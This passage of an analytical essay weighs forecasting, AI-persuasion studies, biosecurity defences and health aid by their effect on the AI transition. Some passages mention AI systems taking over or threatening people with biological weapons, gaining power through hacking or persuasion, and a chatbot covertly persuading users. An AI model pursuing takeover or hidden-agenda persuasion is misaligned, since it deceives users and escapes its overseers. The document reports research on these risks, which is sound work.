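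Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of misuse. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The measures it took or threatened included excluding Anthropic from military supply chains and forcing it to change a model. A government might need the same powers in a real emergency, so they can't simply be abolished.

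They argue instead for abilities that help a government protect people without making it equally able to threaten them, such as testing AI systems for danger. If there is a 10% chance that a government will misuse a new ability, the ability is still worth having if the harm from misuse would be less than nine times the benefit from proper use. Safety testing probably meets this condition, although an intelligence agency could use the same tests to find out which model is best at hacking. A power to seize control of AI companies might not meet it, because a government could misuse that power to help entrench itself permanently.

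Even testing can go wrong if the wrong people control the results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That could give the centre the direct access to people in power that IFP wants, and some people think it will bring the centre more money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Outsiders can't tell which of these is happening while the centre publishes nothing. Congress could require the centre to publish its main results, with the dangerous details removed, whichever office it reports to.

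## Forecasting and public reasoning

While the American testing centre publishes nothing, legislators and voters have to learn about AI's dangers elsewhere. Some donors want to improve what these people believe and how they reason, which effective altruists call epistemics work. It includes forecasting, where people put probabilities on future events and later check their accuracy. In prediction markets, which are also included, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. Other epistemics work supports fact-checking, and deliberation, where a group of citizens or experts hears evidence and argues before reaching a view. AI tools that help people reason are the newest addition, and MacAskill lists them among the areas that need more people.

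Work on forecasting and public reasoning is meant to improve decisions by improving beliefs. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, relied on roughly that argument. To improve the AI transition, a forecast has to be more accurate than what officials already believe, reach somebody with power over AI, and change what that person does. That change then has to make the transition better, and it might not, because an AI company could use the same forecast to race ahead.

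### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

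| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Assigning a 2.3% probability to an event that then happens earns a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst score of 1. The four misses aren't independent, though, because anyone who underestimated language models would have got all four wrong. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

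Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual forecasters nor the group's median forecast beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which suit simple formulas. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about how dangerous AI is, so officials can't use these scores to decide whose warnings to believe.

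FRI has since set up a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In August and September 2025, it asked them when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a stricter question about AI working alone. Only 17 forecasters answered it, and their median was December 2035.

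In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That was more than nine years before the Metaculus forecasters' median date, although their question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Many of the panel's more optimistic members had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was "close to solving" a problem and might need a year and a half. The solution came about two months later than he had suggested, though from a rival company. Less optimistic members had generally dismissed his statement or not mentioned it.

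The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) question about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, which takes at least two years from publication. A low forecast for 2027 may therefore score well even if AI finds a solution by then. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027, mainly because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. This was good forecasting, but it would have badly misled an official who took 2% to be the chance of AI finding a solution by 2027.

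By May, AI had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast on a measure that matters more for AI policy. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, FRI asked for the longest software task, in human working time, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert in the same survey expected AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work to arrive around 2050, assuming it comes this century. The AI Futures Project gives something similar a 35–65% chance before 2028, so an official could easily cite one forecast to justify waiting or the other to justify hurrying.

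Experts keep moving their AI forecasts earlier. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. So it seems reasonable to expect AI somewhat sooner than the median expert does, but we can't work out how much sooner from past errors.

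### Whether anyone acted on a forecast

Even an accurate forecast is worth nothing to a regulator that would have done the same without it. Suppose new safeguards cost 10 units and would prevent 50 units of harm if a dangerous AI ability arrives this year. They are worth requiring if the chance of its arrival is above 20%. The regulator thinks the chance is 10%, so it does not require them. It then commissions a forecast, which has an 80% chance of coming back at 5% and a 20% chance of coming back at 30%. At 30%, the regulator would require the safeguards, spending 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 15. The forecast is therefore worth 20% of the 5-unit gain, or 1 unit. If it could only come back at 5% or 15%, it would be worth nothing, because the regulator would not require the safeguards in either case.

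There is little public evidence that a forecast has changed a decision about AI. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a forum post by a former top-ranked trader on the prediction market Manifold, argues that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and should have visible results by now. Its author can point to hens freed from cages and lives saved by bednets as results of other work, but not to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. The author thinks forecasting survives because it is fun and part of the movement's culture. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* had earlier made a similar complaint about two funded platforms, Metaculus and INFER, and doubted that private influence made up for their poor public record.

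FRI's chief executive replied that much of the impact is confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' scaling policies (rules about which safeguards they need as models become more capable) and advised senior American national security officials. Someone from the Swift Centre, another forecasting organisation, said the centre had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team. These claims may well be true, but they come from people whose jobs depend on forecasting. Outsiders can't check whether the companies or officials would have made the same decisions anyway, or whether those decisions were good.

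The clearest public case is a grant programme for better AI tests. Forecasters in FRI's tournament expected AI to reach top marks on most existing tests soon, and FRI found that progress on those tests didn't explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. FRI's chief executive says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, to fund the programme, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. The forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but a more accurate forecast would only have strengthened the case for new tests.

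Forecasts have probably had more effect on careers. 80,000 Hours uses them when advising people, and the scenario *AI 2027* reached a wide audience. One commenter thought the American vice president had read it. But *AI 2027* is a long, reasoned narrative supported by forecasts, so we can infer little about tournaments or markets from its success.

A superforecaster who works at the charity Founders Pledge made a subtler defence of forecasting. He doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. But when he investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to saw the forecasts as a side effect. They valued having to ask precise questions and bring disagreements into the open. That is plausible and testable. One researcher in the discussion is already planning a randomised trial of whether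 forecasts affect decisions in her field.

A commenter on a later copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* says that FRI's defence is mostly empty without its arguments about AI, so forecasting should compete with other AI safety work for money. FRI's chief executive agreed that this comparison seems broadly right, since most of FRI's funding has gone to AI-focused projects. This counts in FRI's favour under Lewis's recursive test, because FRI chose its questions for the sake of AI. But it also means that forecasting must achieve much more to justify its funding. At $5,000 a life, $100 million of bednets saves 20,000 people, and forecasting would match that by cutting the risk of extinction by 2.4 in a million. If one well-informed decision could cut the risk by one in 10,000, forecasting would need only a 2.4% chance of causing that decision to match bednets.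 But at the hypothetical rate used earlier, $100 million of direct AI work would cut the risk by one in 10,000, so forecasting would have to be certain to cause the decision to do as well.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for transformative AI. That seems sensible if reviewers compare those grants with other AI work. Forecasts may become much cheaper. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the best human forecasters on Metaculus still beat individual AI systems in May, but the systems were improving steadily. Cheaper forecasts will help policy researchers who currently can't get answers to their own questions, but won't help much if officials already ignore the forecasts they have.

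### AI that persuades

Other epistemics work tries to protect people from being misled, and two experiments from 2026 are relevant to how much protection they need. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typically rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings about 14 points further than an unrelated chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8 points, and just under 10 after coaching from the same AI. In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

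AI seems to be more persuasive than human debaters because it writes more. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with how much of what the partner said was false.

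Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale detected a small shift. By comparison, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

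The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. This rarity explains only part of the result. Adjusting for the people it never reached doubles the effect, but that is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is a weak argument.

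The gap between 1 and 21 also depends on timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21 points faded by the same proportion, about 3 would remain.

The British experiment makes it look more valuable to protect people who have long conversations with AI about a decision. It also suggests that developers have to ensure accuracy, since listeners can't. The American experiment makes it look less urgent to protect the general public from a chatbot with a hidden agenda. Users noticed even this restrained attempt a little, and were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and looking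 for changes in the answers. However, a determined company might build a more effective chatbot than the one in the study by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to.

Neither experiment studied officials, who may matter most for AI policy. A legislator's aide who asks a chatbot to explain an AI bill is having the kind of conversation that the American voters rarely had. AI companies also have an interest in what the chatbot says about that bill. Auditing chatbots' answers about AI regulation would cost little and would directly test whether they favor the companies.

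### Media literacy and forecasts that trigger a policy

General work such as media literacy takes a much longer route to AI decisions. People have to learn to judge claims better, apply this to AI, and vote or campaign differently, and then politicians have to respond. Some of the early steps may work. Orchinik and Rand (2026, cited in Velez and colleagues) found that a light-touch lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against AI political persuasion. But if people can't tell true claims from false ones, a lesson that makes them warier of AI may also make them reject accurate warnings. Media literacy can still be worth funding for its direct benefits, such as fewer people falling for scams or bad medical advice.

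A forecast has a much clearer route to affecting the AI transition when it is tied to a decision. Suppose an AI company needs nine months to build safeguards against misuse by would-be bioterrorists. It could promise to start once a panel puts the chance that its models will seriously help such people within a year above 20%. It would then be clear who would use the forecast and what they would do in response, and outsiders could check whether the company kept its promise. FRI's chief executive thinks prediction markets are poorly suited to questions like this because they give traders little reason to work on unlikely events or explain their reasoning, so the company would do better to pay a panel directly.

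The record on AI progress shows how such a trigger could fail. With a threshold of 20%, the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts would have set it off for only one of the four achievements in the table, and the experts' forecasts for three. A lower threshold would catch more real dangers but also cause more false alarms. A company could add a second trigger based on tests of its current models, so that it still acts if the panel is too slow. It should also ask the panel when the ability will exist, rather than when an official body will recognise it. Recognition may come later, so a 2% forecast for it could be accurate even a year before the ability arrives.

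## Biosecurity and resilience to shocks

An AI company that delays a dangerous model can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one a few months later. Some donors therefore want to make society harder to hurt, whatever the companies do. Biosecurity, the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks and limiting their harm, offers unusually practical ways to do this. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, points out in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* that anything designed to infect people has to get into their bodies first. A respirator that keeps a pathogen out works equally well whether the pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an AI system.

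Many people regard biosecurity as the strongest case for judging work in other cause areas by its effect on the AI transition, largely because there are few steps between respirators and fewer deaths, and engineers can test most of them. But they often merge two reasons for funding biosecurity. The first is that AI might make biological attacks and accidents more likely, so that each defence prevents more deaths. The second is that good defences might make the AI transition go better, because a less vulnerable society has more time to decide what to do about AI and less reason to panic. Only the second reason is about an effect on the AI transition. A worse threat increases biosecurity's direct benefit, which matters just as much to someone with no interest in the transition.

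Suppose $100 million of defences would cut deaths in a severe engineered outbreak by 10%, and that such an outbreak would kill 10 million people. If the chance of an outbreak is 1%, the defences save 10,000 expected lives, half as many as the same money would save through bednets at $5,000 a life. If AI raises the chance to 3%, they save 30,000, one and a half times as many as bednets. Biosecurity then saves more lives than malaria work for the same money, without affecting the AI transition. For its AI effect to be as large as this direct benefit, the $100 million would also have to cut the risk of extinction from AI by 3.7 in a million.

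### Does AI make attacks easier?

To show that AI worsens the threat, we need evidence that it helps people do dangerous biology they couldn't otherwise do, and that some of them would try. AI does help a lot on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

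Laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people with little laboratory experience attempted five practical tasks, with or without language models. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues of the Institute for Progress, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the measured effect on novices was not significant as of mid-2025. That can be consistent with models scoring well on written tests, since someone can know what to do and still fail to do it. But models have improved a great deal since then. SecureBio, an organisation that tests them for biological risks, reports that the leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested, each in their own field. Donors would learn more from repeating the laboratory trial with current models than from another written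 test.

Motive is harder to study. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that AI doesn't yet give someone who wants to cause harm much more reason to choose biology, because it also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier to plan. That is a good reason to doubt that attackers will switch to biology, but the number of biological attacks could still rise if AI increased attacks of every kind. Accidents don't require a motive, and GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* expects AI to draw more people into ambitious biological work, including hobbyists and labs without proper safety staff.

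AI probably worsens the threat, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The uncertainty matters less here than for bednets and diplomacy, because most of the defences would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

### Do defences buy time?

To show that biosecurity improves the AI transition, we need evidence about what governments, companies and AI systems would do differently. One argument concerns people who want to build superintelligence quickly so that it can protect us from engineered plagues. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) replies that AI will speed up biology in general before it can control how people use biology. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, people could learn how to make the worst pathogens within that decade. A slower transition would give people more time to align AI but expose them to the biological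 risk for longer.

Physical defences would make a slow AI transition safer. Snyder-Beattie used to think protecting everyone would have to wait for the wealth that advanced AI might create, which would be a reason to develop it quickly. His team now thinks existing respirators and air filters could protect a household even in extreme scenarios, and that philanthropists might be able to buy enough to protect tens of millions of people. If that is right, it removes one of the better arguments for rushing AI development.

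Fist and colleagues worry more about panic. They fear that a backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres, and they think resilience could let AI advance further before anyone needed to slow it down. Their best example comes from cybersecurity. The US government restricted deployment after Anthropic released its Claude Fable model in 2026, and Fist and colleagues suggest it might not have done so if important software had been secure and experts had been able to patch new flaws quickly. This is plausible, but it is a guess about a single case outside biosecurity. Researchers could test the idea more directly by presenting officials with imagined AI-assisted outbreaks, including a large stockpile of respirators in half of the scenarios, and comparing the restrictions they choose.

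Calm could also do harm. Respirators don't stop an AI system from gaining power through hacking or persuasion. If a government would have slowed AI down out of fear of biological misuse, good defences might leave it with too little reason to deal with the other dangers. Even if calm is 70% likely to help and 30% likely to do equal harm, its expected benefit is only 40% of what it would be if calm were certain to help. AI companies would also find it easier to sell powerful models to a society that felt safe, so their enthusiasm for resilience is weak evidence that it improves the transition.

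Defences might also affect who gets to use AI. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* discusses a trade-off between preventing misuse and avoiding overly centralised control of AI. If a model is too dangerous for the public, a government may restrict it to a few trusted users, who then gain power over everyone else. Better defences would let more people use the model safely.

Biosecurity affects the AI transition most directly by limiting what AI systems could achieve with biological weapons. Snyder-Beattie thinks most of the existential risk from biology is indirect, and finds it especially hard to rule out scenarios in which AI uses biological weapons to take over or to threaten people. Such a threat is weaker if people can survive the weapon. But a system capable of taking over might choose another method, so blocking this one would reduce the risk of a takeover by less than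 the share of scenarios that involve it. A donor should also count the lives saved in these scenarios only once, as part of either the direct benefit or the AI effect.

### Choosing among the defences

Lewis's recursive test implies that a donor who funds biosecurity for its effect on the AI transition should choose somewhat different projects from a donor who is worried about flu. Snyder-Beattie thinks more than 99% of the biological risk of human extinction comes from technology, though he says a natural flu pandemic could easily kill one to ten million people. Preparing for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic makes sense against natural outbreaks, but an attacker can choose a pathogen outside those families.

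| Defence | Against natural disease | For a safe AI transition |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | No use | High priority |
| Pathogen surveillance | Track known diseases | Detect anything new, within days |
| Protective equipment | Mainly for health workers | Also for power, water and food workers |
| Indoor air cleaning | Everyday use in shared buildings | The same, plus emergency methods |
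| Rapid vaccines | Prepare for likely virus families | Keep general capacity ready, but buy equipment first |

Among biosecurity measures, the value of DNA synthesis screening depends most on the funder's aim. Screening means that companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) recommends that the US make screening compulsory, judge sequences by their function, and apply similar checks to the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. A funder who cared only about natural disease wouldn't pay for any of this, because natural outbreaks don't involve synthetic DNA. But if AI gives attackers the knowledge they lack, ordering DNA may be one of the last steps that anyone else can detect.

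The right surveillance method depends on the aim. Traditional systems look for known diseases, while metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of, say, wastewater. In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie proposes that the world should be able to recognise any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1% of people. If infections double every three days, that is about a month before most of the world has caught it. Laboratory delays make this much harder. The system has to pick up the pathogen when it has infected only about one person in 25,000 if results take 14 days, or one in 2,000 if they take three.

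Protective equipment is simpler, but it may be the best value for money. Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, reusable rubbery masks with filters. Each typically costs less than $50, keeps out at least 99% of particles and lasts more than ten years in storage. If two people both wear respirators that also filter exhaled air, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them. He cites studies suggesting that protecting 12 to 45 million workers would probably keep American infrastructure running.

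He thinks a concerted effort could stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027. That may be too optimistic, because it works out to less than $17 each and the prices he lists for this type start at $20. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make them for less than $5, though, so the lower figure is possible. People would also have to wear the respirators properly. He expects them to if infection means certain death, but they might not in an outbreak that kills one in fifty people. Countries' preparedness scores did little to predict how they fared against COVID-19, so even a full stockpile should offer only limited reassurance.

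The two aims overlap most in indoor air cleaning, with filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light. *Everyday Clean Air* argues that this equipment has to be in normal use before an emergency, perhaps in a tenth of rooms, because otherwise few factories will make it and few people will know how to install it. An office that buys air cleaners to prevent colds also helps build the industry that an emergency would need. Lewis needn't find this convergence suspicious, because the same purchases serve both purposes. Building that industry will take years, so *The four pillars* also proposes a guidebook or AI assistant that would help ordinary people turn a building into a protected space within two weeks. Hardly anyone would fund such a tool to prevent flu. Developing and testing it might cost $5–10 million a year.

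Experts disagree most about medicines. Snyder-Beattie fears that even antivirals that work against many viruses would be too narrow to stop a determined attacker, while Fist and colleagues want the government to promise in advance to buy them. Snyder-Beattie does want the world to be able to develop vaccines quickly once it has identified a pathogen, but he ranks this below equipment because a crisis would bring vaccine developers more money and information, while respirators have to be in place before it begins. His ranking makes sense for an engineered attack in the next few years, but vaccine research should probably rank higher for a donor who expects the next pandemic to be a natural flu.

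Fist and colleagues give another reason to start with physical defences. AI can increasingly supply the information and practical know-how that attackers mostly lack. It can't provide factories, equipment and suitable buildings as quickly, and those are what defenders mostly lack.

### What funders and AI companies did

Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already given more than $150 million in 2026 when it announced that it was scaling up. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, it said that AI could make it easier for people to acquire biological weapons, that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways, and that well-meaning scientists might create something catastrophic.

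AI seems to have changed the size of this programme more than its contents. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* says the funder's work began five years before COVID-19 and focused particularly on technological risks. In February 2025, before the expansion, Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, listed grants of $3.4 million for SecureBio's sequencing work and about $750,000 for a study of far-UVC, a germ-killing light. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call still covers clean air and protective equipment. An unchanged list of projects would normally fail the recursive test, but it is reasonable here because AI worsens the threat the funder was already working on. AI is also not the only reason for the growth, since Coefficient Giving expects new donors to enter the field and is expanding its global health and animal welfare work at the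 same time.

Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, is finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and life sciences in the years ahead, but hasn't said how much will go to biosecurity. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem, since society also needs institutions and infrastructure that can cope with AI. In biosecurity, the foundation will favour defences that work against any pathogen, because AI could help people create many different threats.

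One of the foundation's grants gives SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time between sample and result from 14 days to three. SecureBio argues that the world needs defences that don't depend on any single company's safeguards. The grant creates a conflict of interest, because another part of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models. SecureBio says its testing team has separate leaders and budgets, and that the foundation placed no limits on what it can publish. Outsiders could check whether these arrangements work by comparing the team's findings on OpenAI's models with those of other testers.

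OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a month after backing another biosecurity startup, Valthos, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). Red Queen Bio's co-founder wants defences to grow at least as fast as the ability to misuse AI. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promised vetted researchers and governments access to its biology models, so that they can build defences before less responsible people use similar models for harm. OpenAI accepts that this also depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public trust.

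### Using pandemic infrastructure in an AI crisis

Rethink Priorities suggests that pandemic infrastructure would help in an AI crisis. This is clearly right if the crisis is an AI-assisted outbreak, but less clear if AI agents shut down the banks or a company loses control of a model. Wastewater sequencing can't locate a stolen model, and respirators and vaccine factories wouldn't get the banks working again.

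Staff are more adaptable. People who have managed an outbreak know how to run an emergency centre, allocate scarce supplies and tell the public what they don't yet know. They would still need experts to explain what the AI system was doing, and someone would have to move them to where they were needed. Fist and colleagues would make security agencies responsible for cyberattacks and the Treasury responsible for financial risks, so most of the US government's pandemic staff would be outside the departments responding to a banking failure.

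Communication channels work only if they reach the right people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want health, agriculture, intelligence and law enforcement agencies to share data to tell quickly whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The links between intelligence and law enforcement would also help trace an AI-assisted attack. But a health minister's contacts abroad are mostly other health ministers, and they have little reason to discuss AI outside pandemic treaties. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* describes a more suitable channel, an international system for flagging biosecurity threats from AI, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative is developing with OpenAI's money.

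Whether emergency powers meant for pandemics would also help in an AI crisis depends on how legislators write them. A quarantine law lets officials confine people but not software. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a fund that would automatically release money for disease monitoring and testing in an emergency, but a fund triggered by disease wouldn't release money when servers fail. A general power to hire experts and buy equipment within days would help in both kinds of crisis, although governments can misuse general powers more easily.

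If a quarter of a pandemic programme's budget pays for staff, communication channels and powers that could also be used in an AI crisis, and these work half as well there as ones designed for it, then $100 million of pandemic preparation includes the equivalent of $12.5 million of preparation for an AI crisis. That is useful, but a donor who mainly wants to prepare for an AI crisis should fund that directly. A cheap way to start would be to have an existing pandemic team respond to a simulated AI cyberattack in its next exercise, and record every person it can't reach and every order it lacks the authority to give.

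## Global health and animal welfare

A pandemic team might be of some use in an AI crisis, but bednets and cage-free eggs wouldn't be, so anyone who values them for their effect on the AI transition has to rely on a much longer chain of causes. Global health and animal welfare are the hard cases for this way of judging work, because we know fairly well how they affect children and hens but hardly anything about how they affect AI.

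### From a clinic to an AI treaty

In *How does Animal Welfare/Global Health affect AI Safety?*, Hinchcliffe suggests that health work could affect AI safety by easing the burdens on governments, which would give them more room to make peaceful agreements. A state with fewer epidemics and rebellions might also be able to spare people for AI negotiations. Poorer countries might then get more say in how the world shares AI's gains.

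Health work may also do harm by producing more chip engineers and AI developers, though Hinchcliffe notes that some of these people might work on safety instead. Economic growth could also bring AI companies more customers and money. But much of this harm is slow. At $5,000 a life, the $276 million Congo grant saves about 55,000 people, most of them small children. If one in 1,000 went on to work in AI, that would be 55 people, starting in the 2040s. By contrast, pressure on a health ministry could ease somewhat within a single malaria season. Short AI timelines therefore weaken the harmful route more than the helpful ones, although parents who miss fewer days of work add to growth immediately.

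Relief can also help bad governments. Persuasion's *Fight AIDS in Africa, Not Democracy* argues that autocrats know donors are unlikely to cut off HIV drugs, whatever happens to elections, so donors lose leverage over them. If the AI transition goes better when governments answer to their citizens, this effect counts against health aid.

### What happened when American aid stopped

Researchers can at least study the first link in the chain. In January 2025 the US government halted nearly all its foreign aid within days, for reasons unrelated to events in the recipient countries. Researchers could therefore compare places that had depended heavily on the aid with places that hadn't.

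Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in *Science* of how the cuts affected conflict in regions of Africa. Graham (2026) committed to a method for *Aid shocks and political conflict* before looking at the results. Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026) compared whole countries in *Aid, Interrupted*, and the Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* extended an earlier version of their work.

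| Source | Places compared | Change where dependence on aid was high |
|---|---|---|
| Harris Public Policy | 870 African regions | All conflict up 12.3%, battles up 7.3% |
| Center for Global Development | Over 700 African regions | All conflict up about 5% |
| Graham | 278 regions, mostly African | Violent events up 40% in the first six months |
| Tan and colleagues | 44 African countries | Battles up 12% at first, no clear change in all conflict combined |

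Graham's 40% is the least certain of these figures. On the scale Graham used, the estimated rise is closer to 49%. If regional trends could have diverged as much after the cuts as they had before, the plausible range runs from under 2% to more than 120%. Grist's *Trump gutted USAID. Hunger and violence followed* quotes Zia Mehrabi, an outside researcher who reanalysed the *Science* study's data and remained unconvinced. He called its results "early and tentative", partly because the government was cutting other international funding at the same time.

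Still, the studies make it fairly likely that stopping aid suddenly caused some violence. They are weaker evidence that buying more nets would prevent violence. American aid also paid for food, farming and peacebuilding, and none of the four studies isolates health programmes. Graham found that the effect had faded after about six months, even though many programmes never restarted. Regions that permanently lost more of their programmes didn't see a larger increase in conflict. Graham's explanation is that armed groups took the sudden stop as a sign that the government was weak, and attacked while they thought they had the advantage. If so, the violence came from the suddenness of the stop, and a modest new health programme wouldn't reduce violence.

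The stability effect also looks small next to the direct one. The Center for Global Development analysis estimates roughly 1,000 extra conflict deaths in 2025. Two researchers at the same think tank projected that the aid cuts caused a total of 500,000 to 1,000,000 deaths that year. Their projection is rough, but the comparison would change only if it were far too high. Since extinction would kill everyone alive today, the added instability would have to raise the risk of extinction by about one in 16,000 to match the lower figure in expected deaths.

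Evidence about health aid specifically is weaker. *Has development assistance for health facilitated the rise of more peaceful societies* (2018) covers 47 countries in the World Health Organization's Africa region from 2005 to 2014. American health aid of at least $4 a person was associated with a fall of 7.6 points (plausible range 0.5 to 14.6) on the Fragile States Index, which runs up to 120. Countries improved immediately, which is odd if better health was the cause, because a healthier population should take years to make a state more stable.

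Another explanation is that the US funded countries whose governments were already doing well. PolitiFact raised this problem when it rated a claim that PEPFAR, the large American HIV programme, had made countries more stable "Mostly False". The US had chosen the countries carefully, and many were improving before the programme began. Even supporters of using health aid for diplomacy, such as Gupta et al. (2018), admitted that proof of a direct causal link "remains elusive".

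### Goodwill towards the donor

Health aid seems to make people like the donor more. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) found that American HIV aid substantially improved opinions of the US. The US might give more to countries that are already friendly, so the study used the severity of each country's epidemic to isolate the effect of the aid. Good Authority's *Ending US foreign aid hurts far more than aid programs* describes research in which doubling PEPFAR aid improved the ratio of approval to disapproval by 20%. In a country where 60% approved of the US and 30% disapproved, that would raise approval to about 64%.

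Think Global Health's *US soft power next steps after foreign aid withdrawal* suggests that this goodwill fades once people come to expect the help. In a survey of 16 countries, Pew Research Center (2026) found many people unsure how the American aid cuts would affect their own country, so some of them probably never knew that the United States helped fund their clinic.

Private donors also have less reason to expect their health aid to make an AI agreement easier by improving opinions of the US or China. That effect would depend on people knowing that the US or China paid for the aid. Nets from the Against Malaria Foundation earn goodwill mainly for the foundation, rather than for a government that could negotiate an agreement.

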